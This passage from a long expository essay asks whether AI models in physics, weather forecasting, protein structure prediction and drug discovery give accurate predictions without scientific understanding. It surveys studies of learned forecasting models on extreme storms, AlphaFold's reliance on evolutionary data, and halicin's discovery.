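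Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a transformer to represent forces with much weaker assumptions. They traced the failure in Vafa's experiment partly to how it recorded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn during training which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so the network represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud. A model that represents positions this imprecisely cannot calculate distances accurately, and it needs distances to calculate forces.

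Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added a little random noise during training, which stopped small errors from growing. Their model predicted simple orbits well, but it did not use Newton's approach. Given the last 100 positions, it represented the length and width of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. It was apparently fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done.

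The forces became precise only when the team let the model see just two positions. Two points are too few to fix an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method, in which

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet moves from position 10.0 to 10.9 in one time step, for example, it would reach 11.8 in the next with no force acting on it. If gravity pulls it back by 0.1 over that step, it reaches 11.7. A model given only 10.0 and 10.9 has to compute the 0.1, which requires something equivalent to the force.

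The model that fitted ellipses still made the more accurate predictions, because averaging over 100 points makes it less sensitive to noise. A team choosing by accuracy alone would pick this model, which leaves out the forces. That would be the right choice for printing an almanac but not for steering a spacecraft, because once the engine fires, the craft leaves the ellipse that its last 100 positions fit. Someone who knows the forces can add the engine's thrust to the Sun's pull. Ptolemy's epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones, had the same limitation, although they predicted the planets' positions well for a thousand years. According to The Transmitter, Newton's main advance on them was to cover orbits, falling apples and tides with a single law.

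Liu and colleagues found the forces inside the network by checking whether its activity matched them. They chose to check for force because they already knew it was the important quantity. If a similar model had learned an unknown law, they would not have known what to check for.

### How learned models took over part of weather forecasting

Meteorologists have known the basic equations of the atmosphere for more than a century. A physics-based forecast begins with observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft. Because these leave large gaps, a computer combines the observations with a recent short forecast to estimate the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid, a step called data assimilation. The computer then uses the equations to calculate how conditions at each point will change over the next few minutes, and repeats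 the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate rules for clouds and other things smaller than the grid spacing.

Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starts. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 15 out of 50 forecasts have rain in Leeds on Friday, the chance of rain is about 30 per cent.

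A learned weather model replaces the physical equations and leaves most of the rest of the forecasting process in place. During training, it receives the state of the atmosphere and adjusts its weights until its output resembles the state six or twelve hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses each output as its next input, so a model with six-hour steps needs 40 of them to forecast ten days ahead. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), often for the years 1979 to 2017. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Most learned models also get their starting conditions from a physics-based system, so they depend on physics even though nobody gives them the equations.

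GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was one of the first learned models to beat the best physics-based forecasts on average. Forecasting centres now use such models every day. ECMWF began running its own, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent, including for tropical cyclone tracks, with about a thousandth of the energy (ECMWF, 2025). *AIFS* (2024), which describes the system, reports that it takes minutes on a single graphics chip, while the physics-based system needs something like a thousand ordinary processors. *Europe's New AI Weather Forecasting Model Up to 20% More Accurate* reports that ECMWF had tested the model for 18 months and that it predicts cyclone tracks 12 hours further ahead. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts more than ten times as fast as the physics-based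 system.

These are large gains, and the gap in understanding is narrower than in the mathematical cases. Meteorologists can still explain why a storm strengthened, but they cannot explain in any detail how the network predicted Tuesday's weather from Monday's, so it is hard for them to judge when it will be wrong.

### Storms and heat outside the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training a model called FourCastNet on data without the strongest storms. A grey swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly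 all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three categories on the five-point scale. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms failed on all the strong storms it was tested on. In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a day. Versions trained with strong storms predicted that this would happen about a day later than it did, but nearly all their forecasts reached the pressure of a Category 5 storm. Every forecast from the version trained without them had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, to a Category 3 storm at most, and nothing in those forecasts suggested that they were wrong.

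The amount of training data was not the cause. When the team removed a random quarter of the samples but kept the strong storms, the model performed as well as it did with the full set. The version trained without strong storms was as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, so its average score would not have revealed the problem.

The model could still apply some of what it had learned to new places. When the team withheld strong cyclones from training only in the western Pacific, the model predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the fully trained version. It had evidently learned from cyclones in other oceans, although it did not learn from deep storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure but get their energy differently.

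The team also checked a piece of physics. Except near the ground, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure, where g is the strength of gravity and ∂Z/∂r is how steeply a surface of constant pressure rises with distance r from the centre. The right side combines the outward effects of the wind V moving in a circle and of the Earth's rotation, f. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the two sides did not match in the area less than about 200 kilometres from the centre, even when the model had been trained on all the storms. A meteorologist could use such a mismatch as a warning, though in this case it did not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

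Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an older model, but they expect other models to behave similarly because they learn in similar ways. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record from 1979 to 2017, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each place and time separately. The learned models were mostly more accurate on average weather, while HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind. The more a temperature exceeded the old record, the further the learned models fell short. Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that it was as if "they had an implicit ceiling".

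In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in Zhang's study each gave a single forecast and had been trained to minimise squared error. Suppose hot air is equally likely to reach a city, making it 40°C, or to miss it, leaving it at 30°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35°C, which is certain to be wrong. A physics-based run predicts one outcome or the other. If it predicts 40°C and the heat arrives, it looks much better, but a test that includes only record days leaves out the days when it predicted 40°C and the heat stayed away. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the test on days when the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But the test still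 compared forecasts of an average with forecasts of one possible outcome.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared how ensembles forecast record heat over land in 2022, using ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, every forecast the physics-based ensemble had made 12 hours earlier was too cool.

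With a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as many records as the learned models, although its probabilities were still less accurate. The ranking also depended on the reference data. The learned models lost some of their lead and sometimes fell behind when the forecasts were checked against ERA5. They were ahead again when checked against 5,778 weather stations, but all the ensembles missed at least half of the records there. The study covers only one year and only temperature.

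The latest results for cyclones are mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN's peak winds were too weak, and the ensemble's were closer to the truth. FGN's error may come from ERA5, which also makes cyclones too weak. FGN still reproduced the way winds strengthen as pressure falls, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. It therefore seems to have learned something about the structure of cyclones, though nobody can say what.

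The findings of these studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A temperature of 40°C was new to London in 2022, but the training data contained many such days in Spain. A model that can apply what it learned in one ocean to another can perhaps also apply what it learned about heat in one region to another. Sun's model, however, was trained on data with no strong tropical cyclones anywhere. Neither Wessel nor Chalumeau removed events from the training data, so their results do not show how today's models would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

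### Checking forecasts every day

Weather forecasters have a very good way to catch mistakes without a causal account. They know within days whether a forecast was right, and they can check it at thousands of places. They can also check the probabilities, since it should rain on about 30 per cent of the occasions when the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance. If a model does well on these checks for a year, forecasters can place a good deal of trust in it for ordinary weather, even if no one can explain it.

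Daily checking works less well for rare events. Suppose a model fails on a type of event that occurs somewhere in the world once in twenty years. An 18-month trial, like the one for AIFS, has only about a 7 per cent chance of including such an event. When an event is rare in each place but common worldwide, as heat records are, forecasters can pool results from many places. This is harder for Category 5 cyclones, because there were only 20 in six years.

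People also have to know which failures to look for, because an average can hide them. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall between 2020 and 2024, but did poorly on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. To find this, someone had to think of separating those storms from the rest. Sun's experiment likewise depended on knowing which storms are physically alike. In both cases meteorologists used what they understood about the weather to make up for not understanding the model.

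Forecasters also can't assume that a bad forecast will look wrong. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) reports that a learned model produced coherent weather even when started from random conditions.

This is a good reason to keep running a physics-based model alongside the learned one. When the two disagree about a storm, forecasters know before it arrives that at least one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tend to make errors on the same events, so a second learned model is a weaker safeguard. But a disagreement does not show which forecast to believe. A forecaster who always trusted the physics in extreme conditions would have underestimated the heat in London in 2022. To choose well, forecasters have to work out why the forecasts differ, and they can question the physics-based model's assumptions much more easily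 than the learned model's.

A changing climate makes past checks less reliable, because the conditions in which a model was tested slowly disappear. The problem seems manageable for forecasts a few days ahead. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and others in which learned models kept fairly good short-term skill in a changed climate, while the Hurricane Florence study cites evidence that such models are biased towards the climate of their training data. Daily checks should reveal this bias as it gradually grows, and a centre can retrain its model on recent years.

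Researchers are also building learned models to simulate the climate decades ahead. Daily checking can't help there, because nobody can compare a simulation of the 2080s with the outcome in time to correct it. Conditions then will lie partly outside the training data, and the strongest storms, which people most want to know about, are the ones that Sun's model got wrong. Physics-based climate models also have serious errors, but people can at least argue about whether the equations will still hold in a warmer world.

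Most of the proposed remedies also rely on physics. KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data. Physics-based models can supply these because they can produce plausible storms that have never happened. KIT also suggests combining learned and physics-based models, which ECMWF is already exploring. Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke considers physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events until such methods work. Wessel's results make his view doubtful for heat, but it still looks right for the peak winds of cyclones.

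But keeping the physics-based systems may become harder to justify. They use about a thousand times as much energy per forecast as learned models, and on most days their forecasts are worse. Wessel and colleagues mention that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now appearing. Such models would not need physics-based starting conditions. A centre that then closed its physics-based system would save money every day, but it would lose its independent check on the learned model and its source of simulated storms. It might not notice either loss until a storm arrived that was unlike any in the records.

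## AlphaFold: protein structures without a theory of folding

Since 2022, biologists have been able to download a predicted shape for nearly every known protein, thanks to AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind. They have never had a workable theory for deriving a protein's shape from its chemical make-up, whereas meteorologists had equations for the atmosphere long before anyone trained a neural network on weather records.

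### What shape a protein takes, and how it gets there

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it works on. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*.

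For decades "the protein folding problem" covered both what shape a given chain of amino acids takes and how and why it folds that way. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal showed why the folding process is puzzling. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can sit in three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying 10¹³ of them every second would take more than 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so folding cannot be a random search through the possible shapes, and something must guide it.

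AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without a theory of folding. A good enough theory would also predict the shape, as Newton's law of gravitation predicts an orbit. It might also help explain why some proteins misfold, which contributes to diseases such as Alzheimer's and cystic fibrosis.

### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, which made the breakthrough in 2020, starts from related proteins in other organisms. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 87, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel and the protein may stop working, unless position 87 becomes positive. Organisms with only one of the changes tend to die out. So if positions 12 and 87 keep changing together across hundreds of species, they probably touch in the folded protein, even though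 74 other amino acids lie between them on the chain.

A neural network combines many such clues to estimate how each pair of positions is arranged. The estimates have to be consistent with one another. If position 12 is 6 ångströms from position 87 (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and position 87 is 6 ångströms from position 140, then positions 12 and 140 are at most 12 ångströms apart. The network turns the estimates into atomic coordinates, then repeats the process several times to refine them. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which researchers have been adding experimental structures since the 1970s.

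AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 70, the path of the chain is usually right, and above 90 the prediction usually agrees closely with experiment. The score helps users notice some failures without understanding the network, but Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids with very high scores were in the wrong place.

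AlphaFold uses clues from mutations that survived evolution to predict the coordinates of the finished shape, and no step simulates the chain folding. It can therefore get the shape right without explaining how the chain reached it, just as a model can predict the rest of a planet's elliptical orbit without calculating the gravitational force.

### Structure prediction from CASP14 to 2026

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet released. The main score is

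GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 70 per cent within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2 and all of them within 4 scores 90, which the assessors had long treated as equal to experiment.

Hill and Stein report that the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had expanded the collection to more than 200 million a year later. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now holds over 260 million, while experimenters have published about 130,000 unique structures in half a century.

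Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind has since dissolved the dedicated team, with some members leaving and others joining different projects. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised, because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success. But he lists questions that remain open, including how proteins switch between shapes as they work and how other molecules bind to them.

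Other groups have continued the work. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that the biomedical institute Biohub released an atlas of 1.1 billion structures predicted by its model ESMFold2 in May 2026. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist, told them his biggest question was how well the model predicts proteins very different from those already known, because the first version had not been especially good at these. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories at CASP17, held in Rome in November, with a system that runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among their answers.

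General-purpose AI models can now predict structures too, but they depend heavily on stored knowledge. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that coding agents did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they could not. The agents were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Ouyang tested an Anthropic model and reached the conclusion stated in his title, *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*.

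### Have the models learned any physics?

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts where a small molecule, such as a drug, will bind to a protein. On one standard test it placed about 81 per cent of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true positions, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method. When the programs were given the location of the binding pocket, AlphaFold 3 placed over 93 per cent that accurately, compared with about 60 per cent for a program that calculates physical forces.

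These figures come from *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025), which then tested whether the accuracy depended on physics. The test used the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket hold it in place. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and made new predictions with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the altered pocket.

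| Change to the 11 amino acids | ATP stays bound in the simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% of the time | ATP in roughly the right position |
| All become glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | Much the same position |
| All become phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | ATP still in or near the pocket, sometimes overlapping the protein's atoms |
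| Each becomes one of very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP still in the pocket, again with some overlaps |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and stays in place nearly half the time in the simulation. The other two changes provide much stronger evidence. Phenylalanine side chains should fill the pocket and leave no room for ATP, yet two of the models still placed ATP entirely inside it.

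CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. The team therefore repeated the test on MEK1, a protein bound to an inhibitor that was not in any of the models' training data. RoseTTAFold never placed the inhibitor correctly, but the other three models left it almost in its original position after all three changes. The team then applied the changes to 285 pairs of proteins and small molecules, using only AlphaFold 3. In more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly before the change, it put the small molecule in the same place afterwards. High confidence scores were little help in spotting the errors. Among predictions scoring above 80, the molecule was in its original position 78 per cent of the time before the changes and 42 to 52 per cent of the time after them.

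The likely cause is the same evolutionary information that makes the models so accurate. If someone changes 11 of CDK2's 298 amino acids, a database search will probably return the same related proteins as before. Most of the network's input therefore stays the same, and so does the structure it predicts.

Changing the small molecule gave more mixed results. The team added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to block the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its pocket. In the simulations, glucose stayed bound 91 per cent of the time with no methyl groups, 81 per cent with one and 6 per cent with two. AlphaFold 3's predictions moved glucose out only gradually as methyl groups were added, and Boltz-1 still placed it near the pocket with all five. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues treat this as the expected response, but their own simulations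 suggest that it was too soon.

Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the comparison depends on the simulations being right. Few users will ever replace a whole pocket, but drug designers routinely ask whether a small change to a molecule will stop it binding, and the glucose test suggests that the models may fail to predict this. Predictions of the protein itself seem to have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that models can predict an unchanged structure for a mutated sequence when the structure should physically change.

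The models may have learned some physics. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly pushed ATP out of the binding pocket when the team replaced ATP's negative groups with enough positive ones. AlphaFold 2 also predicts many proteins well without a similar structure to copy. Newer models may do better on binding. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery offshoot, said in February 2026 that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of unfamiliar cases. That test measures accuracy, so someone would have to repeat the altered-pocket experiments on the new system to find out whether it uses the physics.

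### What biologists did with the structures

AlphaFold does not appear to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found no decline through early 2024 in the number of experimental structures or in how often leading journals published them. Researchers were using the predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is much easier with a similar structure as a starting guess, but new kinds of protein often didn't have one. By early 2024, more than half of the new structures solved from a starting guess used an AlphaFold prediction when no close relative had been solved experimentally.

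Biologists also began to study different proteins. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that already had one, for which AlphaFold added little. Basic research on the proteins without a structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of experimenters' work on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. The change was concentrated in proteins for which AlphaFold made high-confidence predictions.

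One of Hill and Stein's examples shows how a prediction can lead to an explanation. The biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer to be fertilised, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein not previously known to play a part in reproduction. Without needing to know how Tmem81 folds, Pauli's team used the structure to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that Bouncer recognises, and then confirmed this by experiment.

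The evidence for an effect on medicine is weaker. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. They found no shift towards the newly predicted proteins within three years, though their estimate is imprecise and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that papers building on AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who used AlphaFold 2 saw no such increase across all their work, so part of the difference may come from the kind of paper that cites AlphaFold.

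Their study also found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures. This is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's nearly flat total unless other researchers submitted fewer, or the adopters were already more productive. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this difference. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published their study, had support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the methods.

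### Designing new proteins

Protein designers have the reverse problem, since they start with a task and look for a chain that will do it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, without calling a specialised biology model. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

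oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs made with GPT-6 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, including 18 that bound to one target and only one that bound to another. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19 per cent, though a fair comparison would need the same targets. Earlier in the year, Claude had success rates of about 22 to 35 per cent and produced binders for 14 of 15 targets. But Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) stresses that Claude did this by running specialised models, not by suddenly learning protein physics.

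Success at this stage means only that the protein sticks to its target. Later tests determine whether it also sticks to other things, stays stable or has any useful effect in the body. Someone looking for a drug candidate may still be happy with 35 successes, since the laboratory can discard the other 287 designs without anyone knowing why they failed.

GPT-6's designs can come with a written reason, which a bare set of coordinates lacks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) describes how, for a target called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed ways the designed protein and its target might interact, then wrote code to look for shapes that would support them. Biologists can test such a reason. If the model says that a particular amino acid holds the proteins together, they can replace it and see whether the binding disappears. Until they do, the reason is only a hypothesis. Three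 designs for IL-7Rα worked, but the ones that failed may also have come with plausible reasons.

### Did AlphaFold replace understanding or supply it?

On one view, AlphaFold let researchers skip the work that would have led them to understand folding. Those who wanted to calculate a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms had a practical reason to learn how proteins fold, and much of that reason disappeared once a network could predict the shape in minutes. Moult's remark that DeepMind chose a problem with a clear test fits this view, because CASP scores only the final shape, not an explanation of how the protein reached it. Ratti's worry that researchers in molecular biology drift towards whatever their tools do well would apply here too.

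On the other view, AlphaFold gave biologists the structures they need to understand what proteins do. Crystallographers did not explain folding either. They measured a protein's shape and used it to study how the protein worked, as Pauli did with a predicted shape. In Hill and Stein's data, research on the function of the newly predicted proteins rose by about 16 per cent relative to the others, and research on their role in disease rose considerably more by 2024.

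The two views concern different questions, so both may be right. There is fairly good evidence that AlphaFold has helped people understand protein function. The claim that it has discouraged research on folding is plausible, but none of these studies measured that research.

This makes AlphaFold an awkward case for the basic–applied split. The same predicted structure can serve Pauli's research on fertilisation, a company's search for a drug, and a project in Pasteur's quadrant, so the rule has to be applied to each use separately. For someone studying how chains fold, the rule is clear and sensible, because a predicted shape does not explain the folding. Pauli's use meets the rule, since her team tested the idea the prediction suggested.

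A rule that lets applied science accept less understanding would excuse a drug company from understanding why a molecule binds, but it is least helpful there. Masters and colleagues found confident predictions of binding that made no physical sense, and a company looking for new drugs will often work with molecules outside the training data. The company can catch the errors by testing each molecule in the laboratory, but then it loses some of the time the model was supposed to save.

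Hill and Stein's explanation for the lack of new drug research raises a further difficulty. They think the more likely reason is that researchers know too little about what the proteins do, even with their structures predicted. Before a company spends money testing molecules against a protein, it wants evidence that the protein matters in a disease. Hill and Stein doubt that structural biologists had already solved the structures of all the useful targets, because approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of the 4,500 or so proteins that drugs might be able to target. If they are right, applied researchers have had the predicted structures since 2021 and are still waiting for basic researchers to find out what the proteins do.

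## Antibiotics found by neural networks, and older drugs nobody could explain

Doctors have often treated people without knowing how the treatments worked, though drug companies may be waiting for biologists to find out what the newly predicted proteins do. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, when nobody knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without knowing why it steadies mood. Medicine therefore offers the strongest case for accepting less understanding in applied science than in basic science.

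### Four treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

| Treatment | In use since | What people know now | What they still cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | Most anaesthetics strengthen a receptor that quiets nerve cells; a few, such as ketamine, block one that excites them | How these changes add up to unconsciousness |
| Aspirin | 1899 | It disables an enzyme that makes prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever, and a related one that helps blood to clot | Why it can set off Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children |
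| Lithium | 1949 | It blocks at least two enzymes inside nerve cells | Whether either effect is the reason it steadies mood |
| Metformin | 1957 | It makes the liver release less sugar, and it interferes with the way cells produce energy | Which of several proposed targets matters most at ordinary doses |

Aspirin was explained earlier than Zittrain's date of 1995 suggests, but still 74 years after its discovery. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins. In 1995 crystallographers showed exactly where it attaches to the enzyme that makes them.

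If surgeons had waited to learn how ether works before using it, patients would have felt the pain of surgery for more than another century, and the explanation might have been wrong. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton noticed that anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil are stronger. For decades, most scientists took this to mean that the drugs worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found the same pattern in a purified protein with no fat present. Most researchers now think that anaesthetics act on proteins.

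Nobody knows how lithium affects mood, but knowing what the body does to the drug helps doctors prevent a lot of harm. The effective dose is close to the toxic dose, so they measure the level in the patient's blood. They also know that the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a low-salt diet or certain diuretics can make lithium build up.

Carter points out that metformin came out of a long series of experiments by people, including herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. Doctors could therefore rely on experience in place of a known mechanism, which they can't do with a molecule that a neural network has just picked out.

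In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) cite anaesthesia and lithium as precedents for AI-found treatments. They would let doctors use a drug that trials have shown to work, as long as the scientific record labels it as not yet understood.

### What a trial shows and what it misses

A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing why. In the ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, doctors randomly assigned 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to take either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Within five weeks, 9.4 per cent of those on aspirin had died of heart attacks, strokes and similar causes, compared with 11.8 per cent of those on the placebo.

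Chance decided who received aspirin, so the two groups were alike on average in age, diet and everything else, including things nobody had thought to measure. In groups this large, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 trials. The doctors could therefore conclude that aspirin saved lives, and they would have found the same gap whatever they believed about how it worked.

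Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of patients. A reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing at least once in such a trial, and researchers would probably attribute a single case to chance. If ten million people then took the drug, about a thousand would have the reaction.

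Aspirin's link with Reye's syndrome was discovered in this way, some eighty years after the drug went on sale. In the early 1980s American researchers compared children who had the syndrome with similar children who did not, and found that far more of those with the syndrome had taken aspirin for flu or chickenpox. Reported cases had peaked at 555 in a year, but after doctors warned parents, they fell to no more than two a year by the mid-1990s. Preventing the harm required records of who had fallen ill, but not knowledge of the mechanism.

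Trials also reveal little about groups they leave out or barely include. Many include no pregnant women and few people with several illnesses. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women without a proper trial in pregnancy. It harmed about 10,000 children, many of whom were born with severely shortened limbs. Biologists did not discover which protein the drug binds until 2010. In 2018 they showed that it makes human cells destroy another protein that developing limbs need. This does not happen in mice, which helps to explain why tests on rodents could miss the danger. A trial in pregnant women would have revealed the danger, but only by harming some of their children.

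### How a neural network found halicin

Antibiotics are an obvious place to look for drugs without waiting for explanations. Bacteria keep becoming resistant to the existing ones, and a widely quoted projection from 2014 puts deaths from resistant infections at 10 million a year by 2050. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, therefore trained a neural network to predict which molecules would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. (The lead researcher, Jonathan Stokes, is not the Stokes of Pasteur's quadrant.)

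The team first tested 2,560 samples in the laboratory, mostly from a library of approved drugs, with 800 natural products added for variety. Removing duplicates left 2,335 molecules, each marked as active or inactive. The network, which was given no theory of how antibiotics work, treated each molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. It passed information along the bonds several times, so that its description of each bond reflected larger and larger pieces of the molecule. It then combined these descriptions into a score between 0 and 1.

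The team then scored molecules that the network had not seen and tested some of them.

| Collection | Molecules in it | Molecules tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 2,560 | All | 120 |
| Drugs and candidate drugs for human diseases | 6,111 | 99 with the highest scores | 51 |
| Same collection | | 63 with the lowest scores | 2 |
| Library built to find tuberculosis drugs | 9,997 | 200 highest and 100 lowest | 0 |
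| Part of a virtual database, ZINC15 | 107,349,233 | 23 with high scores and unfamiliar structures | 8 |

About half of the 99 top-scoring molecules worked, compared with fewer than 1 in 20 of the training samples. The network also correctly predicted that the tuberculosis library would yield little, giving no molecule there a score above about 0.37, whereas the best scores in the drug collection reached 0.97. It scored the 107 million molecules in four days, and no laboratory could have tested more than a small fraction of them.

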